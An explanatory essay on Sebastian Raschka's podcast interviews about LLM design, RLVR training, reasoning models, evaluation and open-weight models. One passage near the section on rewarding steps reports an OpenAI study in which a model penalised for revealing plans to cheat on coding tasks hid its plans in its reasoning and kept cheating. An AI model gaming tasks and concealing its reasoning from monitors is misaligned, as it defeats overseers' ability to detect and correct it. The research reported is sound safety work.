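# Sebastian Raschka's podcast interviews on large language models, open research and the direction of AI

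## Who Sebastian Raschka is, where he was interviewed and how the models he discusses work

Sebastian Raschka is a machine learning researcher, engineer and author, best known for books that teach programmers to build large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Once trained, it can answer questions, write programs and use other software. Between 2024 and 2026, Raschka gave several long podcast interviews about how these models improve, what people can do with those anyone can download, and how much of a programmer's work AI will take over.

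Raschka came to the subject from statistics and biology. His 2017 thesis talk at Michigan State University, listed on his *Talks and Events* page, was about how proteins bind small molecules. He then became a professor of statistics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and in 2022 he joined Lightning AI, a New York start-up that maintains add-ons for PyTorch, the Python toolkit in which most researchers write neural networks. About three years later he left to work for himself. He explained why he left both jobs in an interview of 17 September 2026, which he excerpts on his website. As a professor he felt stretched between research, grant writing and teaching, and he could not imagine giving roughly the same courses for thirty more years. When he left Lightning AI he again wanted something new, but he also had health problems to deal with first.

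None of those jobs was at a company that trains the largest models, so his knowledge of closed systems such as ChatGPT comes from using them and reading papers.

Manning's *Sebastian Raschka* page dates *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* to September 2024. The book teaches the reader to build a small working model, starting from raw text, and then train it further. The sequel, *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, starts with a model that someone else has trained and shows how to improve its problem-solving.

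### The interviews

Four conversations supply most of the material:

- 19 March 2024: the Super Data Science Podcast's *Open-Source LLM Libraries and Techniques, with Dr. Sebastian Raschka* (2024), episode 767. Jon Krohn was the host, and the subjects were Lightning AI's free tools, the adaptation of existing models and the next opportunities in LLM development.
- 31 January 2026: the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, episode 490. The other guest was Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI. They talked for four and a half hours, about everything from chip budgets to the future of civilization.
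- 26 February 2026: TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), episode 762, on reasoning models, agents and the design of recent LLMs.
- Early 2026: Digital Disruption's *LLMs in 2026*, a programme of the Info-Tech Research Group. Geoff Nielson, the host, mostly wanted to know what is hype.

Raschka has also given smaller interviews. *Unpacking the Essence of AI Education and Innovation with Sebastian Raschka* (Sharma, 2024) is a write-up of a February 2024 session of the series *Leading with Data*. While at Lightning AI, he also spoke with Seth Levine for Learning from Machine Learning and with Lambert for Interconnects, in *Interviewing Sebastian Raschka on the state of open LLMs*. In the most recent interview, hosted by Jake Newfield, he and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber discussed the far future of AI and of human control. Raschka listed it under *Latest Articles* on his home page in November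 2026.

The written records vary in quality. People, not software, typed the Fridman transcript, and the podcast warns that it may contain errors, which it does. Four lines under Raschka's name, at 02:50:22, 03:53:35, 03:57:45 and 03:58:25, appear to be Fridman's. Two of them fall just where a new chapter begins in the list in Raschka's post *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman*, and the host usually opens a new chapter. Other errors change the meaning. "Gemini 3 from scratch" is almost certainly Gemma 3, because Google lets people download Gemma but not Gemini. When Raschka explains why increasing model size alone had stopped being worthwhile, his example in the transcript is "Claude 4.5", but GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025, fits the argument much better.

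The Digital Disruption transcript is worse. It renders Raschka as "Rocha", LLMs as "LMS" and open-weight models as "overweight", and in one sentence about coding it has "Elon Musk" where Raschka evidently said "LLMs". TWIML AI's episode page has a summary but no transcript. Anyone who wants to quote a doubtful line should check it against the audio. His general meaning is easier to trust, because he explains the same few ideas in much the same way to every host.

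### Why he rebuilds models

To study a new model, Raschka reads the paper, looks at the configuration file or the developers' own code, and then often writes a smaller version himself in PyTorch. "Working code doesn't lie," he writes on his website. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that if the code works, you know it is correct. He contrasted this with figures, which can contain mistakes, and explanations in words, which readers can misunderstand. Even the mathematics in a book can be wrong without anyone noticing, he argued, because nobody runs the equations while reading.

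That last step doesn't always hold, because a neural network with a mistake in it will often run, and even learn, only somewhat worse than it should. Raschka more or less concedes this later in the same conversation, when he says that there are many ways to implement a modern LLM and still have it work. Programmers can catch such mistakes by comparing their version with the original. They can load the published weights (the numbers that a model learned in training) into it and see whether sensible text comes out, or compare their code with the developers' code. Raschka's method is sounder than his claim suggests, since his first LLM book includes the loading of published weights, and comparison with reference code was one of the themes of his keynote at the PyCon DE conference in April 2026.

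Raschka told the Super Data Science Podcast that one chapter of the book had about 26 figures and that drawing them helps him think.

The method uses a small model on one machine, so it doesn't teach the problems of large-scale training. Lambert pointed out that a training run on 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic) is practically guaranteed to have at least one of them down at any moment, and that the training code has to handle such failures.

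### How developers make and use an LLM

LLMs read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, an LLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call models that work this way autoregressive.

**Pre-training** is the first and longest stage. The model processes a vast collection of web pages, books and papers, predicting each next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Raschka told Fridman that developers used to include everything they could find but have since become more selective. They now also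 rewrite material, for instance by turning a Wikipedia article into questions and answers, because a model learns faster from clean, well-organised text. He compared a book with a messy Reddit post. Lambert objected that some Reddit data is excellent once filtered.

Mid-training uses the same algorithm on narrower material, such as very long documents. Raschka suspects it got its name because having a "pre" and a "post" with nothing in between was awkward. The order of training matters because new training partly overwrites what a neural network learned earlier, so developers keep the best material for the end.

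**Post-training** covers everything after that, and it shapes how the model answers, follows instructions and solves problems. It includes finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to specialise the model or change its behaviour. Outsiders can also finetune a model if they have its weights. Raschka's rule of thumb is that a model gains knowledge in pre-training, while post-training unlocks its skills. His example is the first ChatGPT, whose underlying model was basically GPT-3, which had the same design as GPT-2. OpenAI added finetuning on sample answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model gets a higher score for the kind of answers people prefer.

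Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human preference with a program that checks whether an answer is right. The model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert's team coined the term, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its model R1. Raschka finds it beautiful how little the developer has to specify. The developer supplies only the questions and the answers to check against, yet the model starts to write out steps much as a student would, and the steps make its answers more accurate. An LLM trained to write such steps before its final answer is called a reasoning model. Raschka puts "reasoning" in quotation marks and warned Nielson against taking the word too literally. He has also run his own RLVR experiments.

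Inference means using a finished model, and **inference scaling** means spending more computation during inference to get better answers. The simplest version, as Raschka described it on Digital Disruption, is to run the model three times on the same mathematics question and take the majority answer, which takes three times the computation. Another is to let the model write more before it answers.

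Tool use means that the model calls outside software while it works. Raschka's example is the question of who won the 1998 World Cup. A model can answer from its training, and may invent the answer, or it can search the web, find the website of FIFA, football's governing body, and report that France won. He considers tool use one of the best remedies for invented facts. In January 2026 he thought users of downloadable models were slow to adopt it, mainly because they did not trust a model with access to a computer's tools, which could wipe the hard drive and so needs an isolated environment.

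### From GPT-2 to mixture of experts

Fridman asked how different current models really are from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Not fundamentally, Raschka said: "It's still the same architecture."

That architecture is the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced it in 2017 with two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and the GPT models kept only the decoder. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of similar blocks then updates. Every block contains an attention module, which adds information from earlier tokens, and a fully connected layer, which processes each token separately. Normalization layers in between keep the numbers in a manageable range.

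For comparison, Raschka took gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. He counted four changes: a mixture of experts in place of the single fully connected layer, a more efficient form of attention, a simpler normalization and a different activation function (the small non-linear step inside the network). His evidence is his own code in the bonus material for his book, which starts from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and swaps components until it becomes Gemma 3 or OLMo, the model of Lambert's institute. OLMo is fully open, meaning that its training data and code are public along with its weights.

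In 2025, developers tinkered mostly with attention, to reduce costs. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. In grouped-query attention, several parts of the attention module share the same stored results. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the results before storing them, and sliding-window attention limits how far back each token can attend.

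Lambert did not dispute the family tree, but he thought it left out a lot. He said the code that trains the models has changed enormously, and that storing numbers at lower precision can by itself raise training speed from 10,000 to 13,000 tokens per second on each GPU. Faster training means more experiments and more data. Raschka replied that speed gives a model no new capabilities. That is narrowly true, though a laboratory that can run 30 per cent more experiments will probably find the next capability sooner. Raschka's claim holds for the blueprint but leaves out much of what has changed since 2019. He did not offer it as a full account, and when Fridman asked where the gains came from, he pointed to the training stages.

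Mixture of experts is the largest of the four changes. Raschka began with the layer it replaces. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections, one from every input to every output, and the model uses all of them for every token. A mixture of experts puts, for example, 256 such layers side by side, each called an expert, which gives the model 256 million connections to store knowledge in. A small additional network, the router, selects which experts process each token. If it selects one, the token takes about as much computation as before. If it selects eight, the token uses eight million connections, about 3 per cent of the total, and the block adds up the eight results, weighted by the router's scores.

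The experts are less specialized than their name implies. A passage of mathematics may go to different experts than a translation into Spanish, but Raschka said that the division is fuzzy and that there is no single expert for mathematics. The design is also harder to train, and training can collapse, for instance when the router keeps sending text to the same few experts and the others never learn anything. He thinks this is why OLMo 3 kept the older "dense" layout, in which every connection is always used. The design saves only computation, since all 256 experts still have to be held in memory.

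Raschka named two alternatives to the autoregressive transformer. Text diffusion models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, update a fixed-size summary with each token, so their memory use does not grow with the text, but everything the model may need later has to fit into that summary. In January 2026 he saw both as options for "the cheaper end", where users accept a compromise, and expected anyone who wanted the best performance to stay with the transformer.

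By late 2026 the second half of that had held up better than the first. Raschka's notes from the autumn describe open-weight models moving from full attention to hybrid and sparse designs, which need less computation for long texts, and his survey of ten open-weight releases from October still covers attention variants and mixtures of experts. Developers still use the transformer, but they now build the more efficient methods into their main models, not only their cheaper ones. Raschka had told Fridman about an early example, Qwen3-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that replaces some of its attention with an operation inspired by state space models. He has also written about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in connection with looped transformers, which send the text through the same blocks more than once.

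All of this is more certain for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose makers publish little about their design. Raschka told Nielson that he saw no radically better architecture coming. He added that such an idea would be worth a trillion dollars and that whoever had it would not have shared it.

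## Reasoning models: what extra training and extra computation contribute

### Paying once or paying for every query

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Raschka described two ways to get better answers from an LLM. The developer can train the model for longer or make it larger, which is a one-time cost. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and use inference scaling, which costs nothing upfront but makes every query more expensive. He said a developer with unlimited computing power would do both. In practice, the choice depends on how many people use the model and how soon a newer one replaces it.

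Suppose extra training would cost $10 million, and the developer could get the same improvement by having the model answer each query three times and vote, which would add one cent per query. The training would pay for itself after 1 billion queries ($10 million ÷ $0.01), or about 5.5 million a day if the model stays on the market for six months. ChatGPT gets far more than that, but a specialist product may never reach it. Raschka's own rough figures were $5 million, $10 million or $100 million for longer training, against perhaps $2 million in extra query costs for a model that its developer will replace in half a year.

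If the $10 million buys a larger model that costs 0.4 cents more per query to run, the developer saves only 0.6 cents per query by not voting, and the break-even point rises to about 1.7 billion queries. If only one query in ten needs a vote, voting adds just 0.1 cents per query on average. Longer training of the same model then takes 10 billion queries to pay for itself, and the larger model never does. Raschka used this reasoning to explain why OpenAI, with its huge number of users, made GPT-5 fairly small. He also guessed that the unreleased models that did so well at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad owed most of their performance to inference scaling, which is affordable when there are only a few problems.

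The calculation assumes that both routes lead to the same quality, but they often don't. A vote cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. To show that larger models had become the worse value, Raschka compared GPT-4.5 (called "Claude 4.5" in the transcript) with OpenAI's o1, a smaller model that got better results by writing more before it answered. He concluded only that there were more attractive ways to spend the money at the time, not that pre-training was dead.

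One of the two inference methods Raschka singled out is majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency. It works when the right answer is the model's most common answer. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a vote among three answers is right 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among five is right 68 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a vote among three lowers its accuracy to 35 per cent. In mathematics, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays.

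In self-refinement, the model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. Raschka's example on Digital Disruption was DeepSeek's mathematics model, whose developers increased the number of refinement steps and had it try each problem several times. The method fails when the model can't recognise its own mistakes. More computation isn't always better. Raschka said that a model in its most powerful reasoning mode may "overthink" a simple task and get it wrong.

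### The MATH-500 experiment

The summary of his TWIML AI interview lists RLVR, a form of extra training, next to these two methods as central to recent progress in mathematics and coding. Raschka told Fridman that he had trained a Qwen 3 base model (one that has been through pre-training but not post-training) with RLVR and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose from about 15 to 50 per cent in 50 training steps, which took a few minutes. He argued that nobody learns mathematics that fast, so the knowledge must have been in the model already and the training merely unlocked it.

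Raschka's book uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to Manning's preview of the relevant chapter. In each training step, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and, in its usual form, dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

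Lambert objected to the choice of model. He said that Qwen's developers had trained it on problems almost identical to those in the test. This is benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. He pointed out that if you change the numbers in a test problem but keep the words, Qwen often still gives the answer to many decimal places without a calculator, which a language model normally can't do. Lambert inferred that it had seen many versions of the same problem, with answers worked out by software. In a May 2025 comparison in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, he had reported that, without running code, OpenAI's much stronger o3 gets about eight decimal places right on such a problem, and OLMo 32B goes wrong at the fourth.

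Raschka first agreed, and said that if the model had seen the problems before, that was one more reason to think 50 steps had taught it nothing new. Lambert still rejected the premise, because nobody had run a controlled experiment and the gain could have several causes. The training might have "unlocked" a skill in mathematics, a formatting habit or a set of remembered answers, and only the first would tell us much about how reasoning models improve.

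### Random rewards and remembered problems

Lambert was a co-author of one of the papers he had in mind. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, for 300 steps with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
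| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 50 steps, which was also the length of Raschka's run. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the wrong and random rewards, and some got worse.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far, say by 20 per cent, from where it was. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can stop decreases but never increases. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects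 roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

According to Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math was likely to write Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65 per cent of answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without.

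Wu and colleagues think memory is the better explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen completed none of the LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which came out after the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later traced the effect to particular layers of the network, where training with false rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall.

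So Raschka was right that a quick gain on this test needn't involve any new mathematics, but it's less clear that memorisation explains his own result. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 base models and found the same problem, though less of it in the smaller ones. Given 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the 14-billion-parameter version completed 43.6 per cent of the problems, the 8-billion version 32.0 per cent and the 4-billion version 21.8 per cent. Raschka's book uses a version with only 0.6 billion parameters, which has probably memorised even less.

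Format may matter more. Without any extra training, the 4-billion base model scored 68.0 per cent when Wu and colleagues gave it the problems as plain text and 37.6 per cent when they wrapped them in the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A base model that starts at 15 per cent may be able to solve many of the problems but fail to put its answer in the place the grading program checks. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims a gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least beat the same base model with a good prompt, which requires no training. Raschka did not mention such a comparison on the podcast. His 50 per cent also left plenty of room for further training, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 77.6 per cent for the finished 0.6-billion model in its thinking mode.

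### Whether the training adds new abilities

Raschka also argued that distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, would not work if the knowledge were not already in the model being trained. He presumably meant that a modest number of worked solutions could not teach a model all the mathematics it shows afterwards. But the stronger model's answers may contain methods that the weaker model never had. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that distillation does let a model solve problems it could not solve before, whereas RLVR often does not. The success of distillation is therefore poor evidence about what knowledge the model had before training on those answers.

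The best evidence for Raschka's view comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarizes an influential 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues: RLVR raises the score when k is small, but the base model often does better when k is large. On this account, RLVR makes good answers more frequent but adds none that the base model couldn't produce. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this account by noting that majority voting with the base model often matches the best results of RLVR. That would fit Raschka's cost argument, since RLVR would then provide, for a one-time training cost, an improvement that majority voting provides only at extra cost on every query.

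Pass@k with a large k is a lenient test, though. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. Training that raised the success rate from 1 to 80 per cent would therefore barely improve the pass@256 score, even though someone who asks once would be far more likely to get a correct answer.

There is also evidence that RLVR can make a model solve problems it could not solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. Luck could account for part of this, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to luck.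 Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the model's pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on problems it already solved more often could lower it.

Wu and colleagues found something similar on problems that Qwen cannot have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions of five and ten steps and gave partial credit for answers that came close. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined the model. Llama also improved with correct rewards, but never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Wu and colleagues think Qwen could already do the single steps and learned to combine them.

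Higher accuracy on each step may reconcile the view that training sharpens old skills with the view that it teaches new ones. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step solution only 12 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. This improvement could be described either way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls it a new skill because the complete solutions were absent from the base model.

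Researchers who look inside the networks haven't settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that RLVR mostly strengthened existing features, but that 13 seemed to arise during training. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that RLVR changed which answers the model gave but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

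I think Raschka's claim is sound for 50 steps on a small model but shaky as a general account of RLVR. Writing in Interconnects in 2025, Lambert expected much longer runs to teach models new behaviour, and pointed to the way o3 searched the web, which he had never seen in a language model before. He guessed that post-training had used 1 to 3 per cent of o1's computation and perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of o3's. Raschka himself told Fridman that developers can keep gaining from extra RLVR computation for longer than from extra training on human preferences, because they can always set harder problems. That is easier to understand if long runs teach new abilities as well as unlocking existing ones.

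### Four ways to test a model

The dispute over MATH-500 is about measurement, which Raschka considers one of the biggest problems in the field. He described four common methods of measurement in an October 2025 article and discussed them again with Nielson.

Multiple-choice tests are the oldest kind of LLM test. MMLU, the best known, has about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25 per cent. These tests are cheap to run and show gaps in a model's knowledge, but people using an LLM don't give it four answers to choose from. Raschka treats them as a minimum requirement and doesn't much care whether a model that passes gets 90 or 95 per cent. He also told Fridman that a change as small as replacing a bracket with a dot can shift the score a lot. Lambert thought this might be a fault of particular models.

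On a preference leaderboard, people see two answers to the same prompt and vote for one, and a formula turns the votes into a ranking. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, a win over an equally rated model might earn 16 points, and a win over one rated 400 points higher about 29. These rankings are flawed because voters reward style. As Raschka pointed out, people mostly ask questions they can't answer themselves, so they have trouble noticing a well-written mistake. Developers can also tune a model to voters' taste, as reports about Meta's Llama 4 suggested.

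Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on checking a model's answers. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the correct one. Raschka uses SymPy, a Python library that can check whether two differently written formulas are equal. He trusts this method most for accuracy, but it works only where a program can verify the answer, mainly in mathematics and code, and it doesn't check the steps that led there.

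In the last method, a second LLM grades the answer against a list of criteria, for example from 0 to 10. This works for free text, and it often works well because judging an answer is easier than writing one. But the second LLM also makes mistakes and may favour a certain style. Raschka advises looking at all four methods together and then trying the model on your own work.

Raschka said the only fair test of a model is one written after its training cutoff, because nobody outside knows whether the training data included the questions. He doesn't accuse developers of cheating. Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, support him. Shao and colleagues' Qwen model gained 15.3 points on the 2024 problems when trained with correct rewards, and 10.2 when trained with random ones. On the 2025 problems, which were too new for the model to have seen, correct rewards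 clearly did better than other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

New tests have drawbacks too. One AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points, so a single run can mislead. In one run by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.3 per cent on the 2024 problems and 16.7 per cent on the 2025 problems, which would suggest that contamination made no difference. Averaged over 16 runs, the scores were 18.3 and 6.9 per cent. Once someone trains a model on a new test, that model's score on it is contaminated as well.

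Another option is to rewrite old problems. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) recast MATH-500 problems as practical situations and tested two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. Oat-Zero beat the base model by 21.4 points on the original problems but only 7.5 on the recast ones. DeepMath-Zero's lead shrank much less, from 32.6 to 27.1. This kind of check would reveal more about Raschka's own experiment than another run on MATH-500.

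### Rewarding the steps, and trusting them

In January 2026, Raschka called the existing method "RLVR 1.0" because it rewards only the final answer. He expected "RLVR 2.0" that year, which would also reward the intermediate steps. This could address a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same score, so training makes correct steps in a failed attempt less likely and mistakes in a successful one more likely.

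Lambert was doubtful about process reward models, which grade each step. Developers had tried them before o1 came out, and many had found them troublesome. He said that researchers were now more excited about value functions, which estimate at every token how well the attempt is likely to end, but that there was very little proof that those worked for language models either.

Lambert's caution looks like the better judgement so far. The 2026 RLVR studies discussed above still concern the effects of rewarding a model's final answer. The leading companies don't publish their training methods in full, so one of them may well use step rewards. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) had already given a reason for caution. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a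 programming task. The model learned to hide its plans and went on cheating, so they advised developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Rewarding valid steps in a proof differs from penalising a model for revealing a plan to cheat, but both put pressure on the text, and a model can respond by changing only what it writes.

Raschka told Fridman that visible reasoning "builds trust" and lets people learn from the steps or double-check them. He had just said that, according to many papers, the explanation may be wrong or even unrelated to the answer and still help the model get it right. The two statements are compatible if checking the steps is kept separate from trusting them as an account of how the model reached its answer. A reader can check a line of algebra without knowing how the model produced it, but this doesn't establish that the written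 steps faithfully describe what the model did. OpenAI's experiment suggests that training can make them less faithful. Qwen's Python answer is a clearer example of the problem, because it looks like a program followed by its output although no program ran.

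## Open models, and when to finetune or build one

### Finetuning in early 2024

Raschka recorded his Super Data Science Podcast interview with Jon Krohn on the day Google released its first Gemma models, about a month before the episode came out in March 2024. At the time, most people who adapted an open model used Meta's Llama 2, whose largest version SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier. Raschka, then at Lightning AI, described three of the company's free libraries. PyTorch Lightning handles the repetitive parts of a training program, such as saving progress and spreading the work over several GPUs. Fabric adds the multi-GPU part to existing code with about five changed lines. Lit-GPT contains well-known LLMs in code short enough for a researcher to read and alter. When Krohn asked what Fabric could do that PyTorch Lightning couldn't, Raschka said, "The boring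 answer is nothing," and explained that Fabric was for people who didn't want all of PyTorch Lightning.

Raschka preferred finetuning to pre-training because it gave him results in days instead of months. His main method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary finetuning changes every number in a weight matrix W, so the change, ΔW, has as many numbers as W. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns ΔW as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 10 × 10 matrix, a 10 × 2 and a 2 × 10 matrix need 40 numbers instead of 100. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A 1,000 × 2,000 matrix has 2 million numbers, and the two narrow ones have 2 × (1,000 + 2,000) = 6,000. (He mistakenly said 400 on the podcast.) The shared dimension, here 2, is called the rank, and he usually chose 8 or 16.

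LoRA also saves storage. A company with ten customers can keep one copy of the original model and ten small sets of changes. Krohn said his company typically trained about half a per cent as many parameters as the model contained, and that finetuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama this way could cost tens of dollars. Raschka had just spent a weekend programming a new variant, DoRA, which splits each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction and learns the two separately. Its developers reported results equal to or better than LoRA's with half the rank.

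When asked where LLMs could improve, Raschka named smaller specialised models, mixtures of experts and alternatives to the transformer such as Mamba. He wondered whether a mathematics application could keep only the experts it needed, perhaps "expert one and eight". By 2026, he was warning listeners of Digital Disruption against the related idea that a company could train a mathematics model and a Spanish model separately and then combine them as experts. That doesn't work because developers have to train the experts together with the rest of the model.

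LoRA's arithmetic still holds, but the choices about when and how to finetune have changed. In 2024, Raschka and Krohn discussed post-training mainly as a way to match human preferences, but by 2026 Raschka's main subject was RLVR. Models can also read far more text at once, so he now tells companies to try a good prompt before finetuning.

### Why he wants models to be open

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Raschka said that some people run an open-weight model at home the way others use ChatGPT. He thought the bigger attraction for companies was being able to train it further on their own data and specialise it in, for example, law or medicine.

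He also thought licences helped explain the popularity of Chinese models. He said Llama and Gemma came with "strings attached", such as a limit on the number of users, while the Chinese models had "no catch". This is broadly right, but a model's nationality doesn't reliably indicate how permissive its licence is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists unrestricted licences for DeepSeek-V3.2 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, but also for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and it lists restrictions on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

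His strongest claim was that open source is "the only way" to train the next generation of researchers. If every model were closed, he argued, people could learn to build one only after a company had hired them, and the company would have no good way to tell whom to hire. Lambert argued similarly that because researchers start from open models, the country with the best ones will attract the best research. He founded the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in July 2025, when by his count China had four or five open models of DeepSeek's calibre and the United States had none.

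"The only way" is too strong if it means that students need the newest models. Raschka's own book teaches the principles with a GPT-2-sized network and a public-domain text. Students do need some published weights and code, but it doesn't follow that anyone should release the most capable systems.

Weights alone also leave out much of what a student would want to see. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin as fully open models. These best fit Raschka's argument about education, but they do not compete with ChatGPT.

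### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta's first three generations of Llama made open-weight LLMs popular. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Raschka told Fridman, in what he called speculation, that Meta's executives had seen how much people liked Llama and wanted a bigger success, so the company built very large models to top the benchmarks. But people had liked Llama because they could run it, modify it and understand it. Hardly anyone could run the new models, and Meta did not supply small ones. He also thought Meta had tuned special versions to score well, so the published results made the models look better than they were.

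Lambert put more weight on the organisation. He said that researchers wanted to build the best model while managers wanted to show results, and that the project "imploded" because of internal politics.

Raschka said open-source developers, himself included, had perhaps been "a bit too harsh" on Meta. The company had given something away hoping for good headlines, got bad ones, and may have reacted with something like spite. That could have played a part, but Lambert gave a more ordinary reason, which was that Alexandr Wang, whom Mark Zuckerberg had brought in to lead AI, was much less keen on open source. The complaints about special benchmark versions were still fair, since users rely on those scores when they choose a model.

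Lambert expected no open-weight Llama 5. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. By October, however, Lambert was listing both Muse and Llama as open-weight families, so Meta may have resumed releasing open weights.

### Three ways to get a model of your own

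Nielson asked when a company should build its own model. Raschka described three levels, with very different costs:

| Approach | Raschka's estimate of the cost | Who should consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-train a model from scratch | Millions of dollars, or up to hundreds of millions for a model that serves a whole field | Companies whose business is LLMs, or rich fields such as law and finance |
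| Finetune an open-weight model | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a very good large model; a few thousand for one of about 20 billion parameters | Companies with many customers or an important special use |
| Write a prompt for an existing model | No training cost | Almost everyone else, at least as a first attempt |

Krohn's figure of "tens of dollars" is consistent with the middle row because he meant one LoRA run on a 7-billion-parameter model, while Raschka meant a competitive product, which takes weeks or months of experiments.

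For the top row, Raschka used DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. DeepSeek priced the training at $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of about $5 million. That implies 2.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly 2,000 GPUs running continuously for 52 days. The figure covers only the successful run, not salaries, offices or, as Raschka stressed, all the failed runs that came before.

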